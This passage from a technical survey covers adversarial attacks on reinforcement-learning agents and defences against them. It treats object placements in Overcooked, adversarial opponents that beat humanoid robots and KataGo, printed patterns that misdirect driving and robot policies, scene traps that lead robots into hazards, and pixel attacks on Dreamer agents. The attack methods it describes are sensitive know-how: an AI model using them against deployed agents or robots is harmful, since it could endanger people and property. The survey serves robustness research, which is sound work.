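Schott, Hajri and Lamprier replaced the second agent with their critic-guided attack, which needs no separate training. They trained drivers in light traffic and tested them in traffic twice as dense. Those trained against the critic-guided environment attack did about as well as drivers trained in the dense traffic. Drivers trained with a refined version of the two-agent method, in which the opponent also plays an average of its past strategies, reached 1,600 metres. Rewarding the opponent partly for keeping its disturbances small raised this to 2,000 metres, significantly less than with the critic-guided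 attack.

At high budgets, trained opponents harmed an undefended driver more than the critic-guided attack did. A more harmful attack is therefore not always better for training. Training against critic-guided false observations did not help at all, probably because the agent learned to treat dangerous-looking situations as safe.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* suggests a way to put different attacks on a common scale. It limits each attack by how much return the best possible response could still achieve, rather than giving all attacks equal budgets. If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, setting α = 0.6 allows only attacks that leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. The definition applies to attacks on both observations and dynamics, but the experiments cover only observation attacks on HalfCheetah.

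*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides software that can disturb observations, actions and physics in more than 60 tasks, though not every task supports every type. The researchers do not rank the three in their tests. They added random noise to HalfCheetah's observations and actions, but tested changes in gravity, wind and body shape on Ant and Hopper, with a different training algorithm. Even the HalfCheetah results do not compare disturbances of equal size, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a different effect on a joint angle than on a motor command.

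## Objects moved before the episode starts in a cooking game

In the highway attack by Schott and colleagues, the attacker repositions nearby cars at every step, which requires control of the simulator throughout the episode. An attacker who only moves objects before the episode starts, for example by leaving a plate on a kitchen counter before a robot begins work, needs far less access. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this kind of attack in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup.

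In the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*). In Wang and Liu's experiments, a single trained agent controls both cooks for 800 steps, in six kitchens.

### What the attacker may change

Wang and Liu divide the state into s^a, the state of the agent (here, the cooks), and s^e, the state of the surroundings. The attacker may change only s^e, and only once, before the first step. The altered kitchen must be one the cooks could have produced from the standard start. The game's physics and rules stay the same.

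The last restriction makes the attack hard to notice, because a cook could have left the plate there during normal play. It also limits the harm. A competent agent could still make soup, because the cooks can pick up and use any object on a counter. In a grid world, by contrast, a state attacker could put the victim in a pit with no exit.

All counters are empty at the standard start, so the attacker can make three kinds of change: placing an onion on a reachable counter, placing a dish on one, or putting onions in an empty pot. Each change counts as one unit, and the attacker may make three changes in total.

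Limiting the number of objects an attacker can change keeps the changes few and physically possible. A per-pixel limit would not work here. The agent's observation consists of 26 grids the size of the kitchen, and adding an onion switches the entry for one counter from 0 to 1. A limit of 1/255 per entry would forbid this. A limit of 1 would allow it, but would also let the attacker change every other entry, which could produce a kitchen without a pot. However, researchers who count objects have to redefine the units for each environment, and two changes with the same count can differ greatly in how noticeable or harmful they are. *SADA* (2018) took a similar approach for camera images, searching over scene properties such as camera position and lighting instead of pixels.

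### Choosing the placements

In a kitchen with 20 free counters, there are 9,120 ways to put an onion or a dish on each of three counters. Wang and Liu play 100 games to measure the score from one starting state, so testing every combination would take about 730 million steps, compared with 10 million to train the agent.

Their attacker instead estimates the damage from recordings of normal games. At each recorded step t, the attacker notes the action a*_t that the policy considers most likely, then estimates how much an added object would lower its probability:

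J(ŝ^e_0) = Σ_t ∂π(a*_t | s^a_t, s^e_t)/∂s^e_t · (s^e_0 − ŝ^e_0)

Here ŝ^e_0 is the altered kitchen and s^e_0 is the standard one. The gradient measures how the probability of the usual action changes with each entry of the observation. Suppose that over two recorded steps the gradients are −0.3 and −0.2 for a dish on counter 5, and −0.2 and +0.1 for an onion on counter 2. The dish scores 0.5 and the onion 0.1, so the dish looks more harmful.

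Because the formula is linear, the scores of separate placements add up, and the attacker can combine those with the highest scores. The attacker leaves out placements that often occur in normal play, since the agent has learned to handle them. The combined score is only an estimate, because a gradient describes very small changes, whereas placing an object changes an entry from 0 to 1. Two objects together may also do more harm than their separate scores suggest.

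The formula also applies the same change at every recorded step, which assumes that the object stays where it is. Wang and Liu state this as a condition on successful attacks:

|ŝ^e_t − s^e_t| ≥ |ŝ^e_0 − s^e_0|

The formula assumes that the altered kitchen never becomes more like the normal one than it was at the start. This is reasonable if the agent stalls, because nobody clears the counter. It fails if a cook uses the object. For example, onions placed in a pot disappear with the first soup, but the formula keeps counting their effect for the rest of the game. The estimate also ignores chain reactions. Once the agent does something unusual, the recorded game no longer describes the situations it will face.

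The attacker needs the victim's weights to compute the gradients, but no access once play begins. Wang and Liu also tested whether the weights of a similar agent would work. They trained five agents with each method and tested each one on the placements computed for the other four. These placements did less damage than those computed for the agent itself, but consistently more than random ones. The agents shared an architecture and a training algorithm, which makes an attack computed for one more likely to work on another.

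Earlier work on starting conditions suggests that an attacker could succeed with fewer resources. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes in which navigation agents never found the goal, and these failures carried over to agents with very different architectures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses a model that predicts how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. The evaluator samples many starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

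### Random placements already do most of the damage

The table shows average scores for agents that learned by self-play, with one policy controlling both cooks, and then received extra training. The last column is the loss from random placements divided by the loss from chosen ones.

| Kitchen | No added objects | Random placements | Chosen placements | Random loss as a share of chosen loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
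| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 | 83% |
| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 92% |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 95% |
| Double Counters | 304.7 | 29.8 | 9.3 | 93% |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 88% |
| Clear Div. | 549.5 | 23.5 | 4.9 | 97% |

On Cross, the agent normally serves about 20 soups per game. With random object placements it serves fewer than two, and with chosen placements it serves about one every four games.

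In Overcooked, most of the harm from moving objects requires no knowledge of the agent, which suggests that the main problem is poor generalisation. The agents always started training with empty counters and had little practice with objects lying around. Random placements did more damage when Wang and Liu left out those that often occur in normal play, which is consistent with this explanation. Attacks on observations usually depend much more on choosing the change carefully. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, random noise caused about a fifth of the loss that a learned attacker did.

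Other Overcooked studies support this explanation. Knott and colleagues found that trained agents could fail when irrelevant dishes lay on the counters. They suggest that an agent has no incentive to explore other situations once it has found a rewarding routine. They also built tests in which the right action is obvious to a person. No trained agent scored above 65%, while a hand-designed planner scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchen states, so most of these situations were manageable.

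Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that when people put plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with the partner they had trained with but only 59 with unfamiliar ones. Starting training episodes from states that arose in games between unfamiliar partners raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 140, although the agents still trained only with themselves.

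### Training agents to cope with clutter

Wang and Liu compared several ways of making the agents more robust, including RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* to defend against small observation changes. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of each action for all observation changes within a budget ε. Training uses the lower bound for actions that turned out well and the upper bound for actions that turned out badly, so the policy learns to act well even in the worst case. Wang and Liu used a budget of at most 1/255, but an added object changes an entry in the observation by 255 times as much, so these bounds do not cover it.

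Another method, varied starts, trains the agent in both standard and altered kitchens. Wang and Liu's own method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), adds a preparatory stage. Without it, an agent that scores almost nothing in an altered kitchen gets too little reward to learn from.

In the first stage, a copy of the agent learns from 20 recorded games. In the normal kitchen, it learns to reproduce the original agent's action probabilities and value estimates. Wang and Liu then add objects to the recorded states and train the copy to act much as the original did without them. Copying the original exactly would teach it to ignore the objects, so they make the target probabilities less extreme with a temperature T:

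π^T(a) = e^{z_a/T} / Σ_b e^{z_b/T}

Here z_a is the network's raw score for action a. If two actions have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.79 at T = 1.5, the value they used. This stage also relies on the persistence assumption, because the objects stay in place throughout the recordings.

In the second stage, the copy continues training with ordinary reinforcement learning for 8 million steps. Episodes start from the standard kitchen, five kitchens that the attack chose, or five random ones.

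The next table gives the scores in two kitchens. "Varied partners" refers to agents that first trained with four partners, each at three levels of skill.

| Training | Cross: none | Cross: random | Cross: chosen | Ring: none | Ring: random | Ring: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra self-play | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 |
| RADIAL | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 273.6 | 138.8 | 103.1 |
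| Varied starts | 391.7 | 173.3 | 90.8 | 311.7 | 240.2 | 221.1 |
| BAT after self-play | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 | 372.8 | 269.6 | 197.2 |
| BAT after varied partners | 460.4 | 333.8 | 206.3 | 456.9 | 389.8 | 308.6 |

RADIAL's protection carried over only partly. Under attack on Cross, RADIAL scored ten times as much as the undefended agent but about a quarter as much as BAT, and its score there without an attack fell by 28%. Under attack on Double Rings, it scored 15.1, less than the undefended agent's 39.4.

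Such uneven transfer seems to be common. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested 17 robust training methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, and found that methods did not reliably work best against the disturbances they were designed for. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that ordinarily trained policies were more robust than adversarially trained ones.

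Varied starts account for much of BAT's improvement. On Cross, they raised the score under attack from 5.0 to 90.8, and BAT raised it to 196.3. In two of the six kitchens, varied starts scored higher under attack than BAT after self-play, by 24 points in Coordination Ring and 16 in Double Rings. The standard error of each score was 11 to 15 points, so these differences are uncertain.

BAT after self-play also scored higher than extra self-play without an attack in all six kitchens, possibly because cooks leave objects on counters in normal games too, so practice with clutter is useful even without an attack. Three chosen objects still lowered this agent's score on Cross by 57%. The attack only approximates the most harmful placements, so a more exact search might find worse ones.

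### Rearranged scenes and robots

Wang and Liu tested only a two-dimensional game in which the agent's input lists every object exactly. Several studies from 2026 changed scenes for robots that use cameras, but none repeated the gradient-based attack. Most of these robots used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and typically learn from demonstrations.

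These robots often cope with new object arrangements but can fail completely in particular ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for one policy across 1,525 scenes with altered object layouts, compared with 97% on the standard tasks. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a cup was 24 centimetres from its base position instead of 20. An attacker could find such a position by trial and error in a simulator, without the policy's weights.

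Irrelevant objects seem to matter less to the robots in *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) than to the Overcooked agents. The study made one change to the scene while the robot was working. Across 14 policies, moving the target object or its destination lowered the success rate by 21 to 52 percentage points, while changes in appearance and added clutter lowered it by 1 to 16. Part of the loss may reflect movements already under way when the scene changed.

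Some ordinary objects are much more disruptive than others. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to the workspace, which lowered the success rates of five policies by 11 to 57 points on average. To separate the effect of the reflections from that of the physical obstacle, they replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape. In 120 matched trials comparing two mirrors with two panels, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 42 trials and only with the panels in 3. By comparison, in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) lowered average success by 31% to 40% using a sphere with a surface pattern optimised for the purpose.

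Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, studied a different failure, in which the robot's normal action becomes dangerous. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might remove an object that is supporting something heavy. The attacker only rearranges objects already in the scene and needs no access to the model. In simulation, five policies caused the hazard in 79% to 93% of these scenes, compared with at most 1.4% after similar but harmless rearrangements. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only scenes in which the standard action triggered the hazard.

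Unlike the Overcooked agents, which fail when added objects disrupt their usual behaviour, these robots fail because they carry on as usual. Wang and Liu's attack would probably miss such traps, since it searches for placements that make the usual actions less likely. The first stage of BAT could make an agent more vulnerable to them, because it trains the agent to act almost as if nothing had changed. Liu, Lei and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the outcome of each action and block dangerous actions. This lowered the hazard rate by an average of 76 points in simulation and by 63 points on physical robots.

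## Opponents and printed patterns that change what the agent sees

An attacker who takes part in the task, for example as another driver or player, can respond to the victim at every step, whereas one who leaves plates on a kitchen counter has no further influence once the cooks start work. The participating attacker changes the environment through ordinary actions, and the victim's sensors record the changes accurately. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that the harm can still come through the observation, because the victim may respond badly to its opponent's posture rather than to anything the opponent does to it.

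Such an attacker needs no access to the victim's software but can make only physically possible changes. Gleave and colleagues point out that other drivers affect a car's camera image but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in the victim's data feed but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

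Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that compete in pairs. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo Humans, a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images.

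The victims were publicly available agents that had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, which here means playing against older versions of their opponents. Those opponents were also learning to win, so one might expect the victims to be hard to exploit.

The attacker controls the opponent and can play any number of practice games, but observes only the victim's actions, not its weights. As in the grid world, the attacker faces a decision process of its own. If the victim has no memory, its transition rule is

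P_att(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where a is the opponent's action, b the victim's action and π the victim's policy. The attacker does not know this rule and learns by trial and error with PPO, receiving a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' own training, or about eight hours on four processor cores.

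In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without touching it. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

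An unusual posture alone does not explain these results. Opponents that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans. In Kick and Defend, the same opponents won up to half of their games, so a high win rate there is weaker evidence of a clever attack.

### What happens when the victim cannot see its opponent

A robot lying on the ground might still win by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value from a typical start of the game. The blocker's body moved as before, and both policies stayed the same. The table gives the share of You Shall Not Pass games that the blocker won.

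| Blocker | Runner receives the true position | Runner receives a fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker's position changes only what the runner observes, so the drop from 86% to 1% is strong evidence that the attack works through the observation. If the blocker had won by obstructing the runner, hiding its position would not have helped. The first row shows that this information is normally useful, since a runner that cannot locate a normal blocker has trouble getting past it. The other contests showed a similar but less clear pattern.

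The table also shows that the two blockers have no fixed ranking, since the adversarial one does better than the normal one against a runner that can see but worse against a runner that cannot. Self-play works best when skill is transitive, meaning that an agent able to beat strong opponents also beats weak ones. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) suggests that agents trained by self-play may be vulnerable because the method assumes transitivity.

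Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against normal blockers. Training against both kinds of opponent largely avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries won partly through physical contact, by tripping the runner, which suggests that the extra training did protect it against confusing postures.

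### An opponent on the other side of the road

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the observation. The adversary won much less often in a sumo contest between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, than in one between humanoid robots, where 24 do. However, the two kinds of robot also differ in shape and stability.

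Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that controlling two of the numbers an agent observes can be enough to attack it. In their simulation, a robot carries two boxes to a cart while a human walks around on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes 12 numbers that completely describe the scene. Two of them are the human's coordinates, which are irrelevant to the robot's task.

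Lim and Soh trained five robots to load boxes onto a cart alongside a human who moved at random. Each robot earned 1 for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and lost 0.005 per step for up to 500 steps. All five came close to the maximum return of 6. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. In the worst case, the mean return fell by 126%, to below zero. A robot that delivers one box earns at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so in that case it must often have delivered none. Typically, the robot stopped moving while the human stayed near the edge of the map.

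The adversaries also affected robots they had not trained against, by varying amounts. One adversary lowered the mean return of one of these robots by 6.05. It also did more damage to another robot than an adversary trained against that robot. The robots differed only in their random seeds, which probably made transfer easier.

The likely cause was that the robots had trained with few examples of a human near the edges, because a human who picks a new direction at every step rarely gets far from the starting point. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who kept to each direction for 5 to 15 steps and so covered more of the area. No adversary then lowered a robot's mean return below 5.27. The new robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so they had not simply learned to ignore it at the input. Lim and Soh do not state whether they trained fresh adversaries against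 the new robots. If they reused the old ones, the result is much weaker evidence of robustness, because fresh adversaries defeated the retrained runners in You Shall Not Pass.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots in these contests were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

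The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. During games, the attacking program could only place stones or pass. It used tree search, with KataGo's network predicting KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first attack worked against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, so Wang and colleagues used about 14% of KataGo's training compute to train a second attacker against a version with that rule. The table shows the second attacker's win rate against the ordinary version.

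| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacking program generally plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

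The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, and then surrounding it. In a game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker started the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the group with straightforward moves until move 189. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to KataGo's creator, David Wu, such programs have trouble evaluating looped groups, which are normally very rare.

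KataGo receives the board exactly as it is, so the problem lies in how its network interprets the position. Masking stones would make little sense here because it would change the position itself. Wang and colleagues instead compared the network's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the loop. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions. Training KataGo on looped positions changed these channels in a similar way, which suggests they are involved in the mistake.

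A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the program's game records and used it without computer assistance. *Human games*, another page on the website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong Go programs.

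The strategy transferred better to another program, Leela Zero, when a person played it. The attacking program, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, whereas Pelrine won six of nine. The conditions were not identical, but a person can adjust the plan to a new opponent, while the attacking program kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

### Repairing the Go programs

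In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the looped attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's training on looped positions, which its developers had expanded by then. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant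 points directly. The table also includes one result from the team's blog post, *Beyond the Board*, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Looped group | 65,536 | 27% |
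| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Looped group, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Looped group, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Looped group, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Looped group | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The other attacks are variations on the looped group. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs learned to beat only the ones they had encountered, not new ones.

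The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's training compute to win most games at 512 visits, but it almost always lost at 4,096. The attacker from the last round was much more successful against deep search, but it used 26% of the defended program's training compute.

Defending against a fixed attacker is much easier than defending against one that adapts, so tests against only a fixed attacker can be misleading. Wu, Wu and colleagues (*ResTNet*, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that started from 24 prepared openings. They did not train a new attacker against the combined network.

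In July 2026, the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformer networks. The project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and planned to use them for self-play. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the architecture will not be enough to remove the weakness, but their transformer was weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks given the same amount of compute. No one appears to have published a test of newly trained attackers against the 2026 networks, so the robustness of these networks is an open question.

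### A pattern beside the track

Unlike an opponent, a printed pattern can't react to the victim, so it has to work unchanged as the victim's movement changes the view of it. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, searched for patterns that would steer a simulated car to a chosen place. The victim drove in CarRacing, a simple game viewed from above, and took the last four greyscale images as input. The attacker could fill one 25-by-30-pixel rectangle at a fixed place beside the track.

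The attacker needs the policy's weights and a world model, which predicts the next image from the current image and action. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained this model on recorded drives with noise added to the actions, so that the recordings included the car leaving the road. They then searched for the pattern that minimises

Σ_{t=1}^{T} ‖o_t − o_target‖²

where o_t is the image at step t without the pattern, o_target shows the car in the chosen place, and T is 25 steps. At each step, the software works out where the rectangle would appear and pastes in the pattern. The policy chooses an action, and the world model predicts the result. Every part of this chain is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects where the car ends up.

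The pattern replaces the ground beneath it, and the limit of ε = 0.9 applies only to the pattern's own brightness values. The pattern is therefore easy to see, unlike the pixel changes in Atari games. The table shows how the total reward over the 25 steps changed.

| Track | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | −10.7% | −32.2% |

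Buddareddygari and colleagues report that the car reached the target location in all three scenes but did not match the target orientation. On the straight track, the target image showed the car completely off the road, but the car ended up only partly off. They give no success rate over repeated trials.

At ε = 0.1, which leaves the pattern almost black, the optimised pattern changed the car's actions no more than a random one had. Moving the full-strength pattern closer to the track maintained or improved the attack, but moving it partly out of view weakened it. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 steps made it less accurate, because the car drove past the pattern, which was then out of view.

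### A printed pattern in front of a real robot

In one version of their paper, Pan and colleagues report a test on an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. They trained it with DQN to drive around an enclosed area without hitting anything. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. The attacker tried to make it choose the action its policy rated worst for the original image, which could lead to a collision.

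A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and nobody can mount a sheet in exactly the planned position. Pan and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern over many simulated variations. They hid parts of the pattern with random masks, so that any piece of it could work, and varied the brightness, contrast and rotation. They then printed the pattern, cut out a random piece and placed it in the robot's view. The table gives success rates over 50 viewing angles for each position relative to the robot's view.

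| Position of the print | Computed with the weights | Computed from queries |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 55% | 50% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |

The attack's success rate was only 4 to 10 percentage points lower when the attacker did not have the weights. These rates are hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues do not report how often a blank or random print had the same effect, or how often the robot collided. A wrong turn in half of the test views could be harmless if the robot corrects itself at the next step, or serious if it is already close to a wall.

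The attacker needs no connection to the robot once the print is in place, but does need the weights or many queries beforehand. Anyone in the room can also see the print.

### Noticing an attack that happens in plain view

People may see the attack without recognising it as one. The Go attacker makes only legal moves, and the person across the road is only standing near a corner. A robot writhing on the ground is easier to notice, but it looks more like a malfunctioning opponent than a dangerous one.

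The activations of the victim's network could also help reveal an adversary. Gleave and colleagues recorded each victim's activations during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, activations were least likely in games against the adversary, and slightly more likely in games against an opponent moving at random. In Sumo Humans, however, activations against unfamiliar normal opponents were about as unlikely as those against the random opponent, so an alarm based on this measure could go off in ordinary matches.

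## Pixel changes aimed at the internal features of Dreamer agents

An attacker who has the victim's weights can choose pixel changes to alter a particular quantity inside the network, such as its memory or its estimate of future reward. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares five such objectives on Dreamer agents, which learn a world model and carry a memory through the whole episode. All five attacks alter the camera image within the same pixel limit, so any difference in damage comes from the objective and how well the attacker can optimise it.

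### How a Dreamer agent works

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version of Dreamer. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates its memory from the previous step: h_t = g(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where g is a recurrent network.
2. Before using the new frame, it predicts what the frame will add. This prediction, called the prior, is a probability distribution p(z_t | h_t).
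3. An encoder reads the frame o_t and corrects the prediction. The corrected distribution, q(z_t | h_t, o_t), is called the posterior, and the agent draws a random vector z_t from it.
4. The actor reads h_t and z_t and produces a distribution over actions. The critic reads the same two vectors and estimates the return still to come.

The learned features are therefore the pair F_t = (h_t, z_t). Suppose a robot's memory records a block sliding left. The prior predicts that the block is now a little further left. The new frame shows that it has hit an obstacle, so the posterior shifts the estimated position back.

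During training, the world model learns to match the prior to the posterior. The actor and critic then train on short imagined sequences, which the model generates from its own predictions without any frames. After training, the agent samples each action from the actor without looking ahead.

### Five objectives with one entry point

The attacker adds a perturbation to the current frame, changing no pixel by more than ε, to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

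| Objective | Quantity the attacker raises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | Difference between the action distributions for the clean and altered frames | KL(π_clean ‖ π_adv) |
| Action entropy | Randomness of the action distribution | H(π_adv) |
| Value suppression | The critic's estimate with its sign reversed | −V(F̃_t) |
| Feature drift | Squared distance of the features from their clean values | ‖z_t − z_t^clean‖² + ‖h_t − h_t^clean‖² |
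| Prediction mismatch | Difference between the posterior and the prior | KL(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t)) |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. F̃_t stands for the features that result from the altered frame.

The last two objectives are similar. In Dreamer's equations, the memory h_t depends only on earlier steps, so changing the current frame cannot affect the second term of feature drift or the prior. Feature drift therefore pushes z_t away from its clean value, while the other objective pushes it away from its predicted value, and these two values are usually close in a well-trained model.

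Zhang and colleagues attacked four agents with the same structure but differently trained features. Dreamer learns features from which it can reconstruct the image. R2-Dreamer penalises features that duplicate one another, Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to match features to the right frame among many, and Dreamer-Pro groups frames around learned prototypes. The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as pressing a button, and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking or balancing a pole. Each result was averaged over 20 runs. Attacks took either one FGSM step or ten steps of ε/10.

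| Agent | Control Suite score without attack (out of 1,000) | MetaWorld success rate without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 943 | 100% |
| R2-Dreamer | 929 | 98% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 903 | 100% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 859 | 97% |

### How much damage each objective did

Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by the area under the curve of an agent's score against the budget ε. They divide this by the area for a perfect score at every budget, so 1 means no loss. Because the curve includes the score at ε = 0, the result stays above 0 even for an agent that fails at every budget above 0. With budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, an agent that scores perfectly at 0 and gets nothing at the other three still gets 0.17.

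These budgets, which they used in their timing tests, are about 10, 20 and 31 brightness levels. A single level was enough to defeat an ordinary DQN agent in Pong.

The next table shows the results for R2-Dreamer, which had the highest average on both sets of tasks, and Dreamer-InfoNCE. Each value is the average of the results for the one-step and ten-step attacks, and lower values mean more damage.

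| Objective | MetaWorld: R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld: InfoNCE | Control Suite: R2-Dreamer | Control Suite: InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Action change | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Action entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Feature drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Prediction mismatch | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |

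Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks on values, features and predictions can do as much damage as attacks on the action. The table supports this for values, since value suppression did at least as much damage as action change in all four columns. Feature drift did slightly less damage than action change in all four, and prediction mismatch did the least of the five objectives. Across all 80 combinations of agent and task, value suppression was the most harmful objective in 32, action entropy in 28, action change in 12, and feature drift and prediction mismatch in 4 each.

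However, the action-change objective may be a poor test of how much an attacker can achieve by targeting the action. The agents' actions follow a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, and the divergence between two such curves is

KL = ln(σ_adv/σ_clean) + (σ_clean² + (μ_clean − μ_adv)²) / (2σ_adv²) − 1/2

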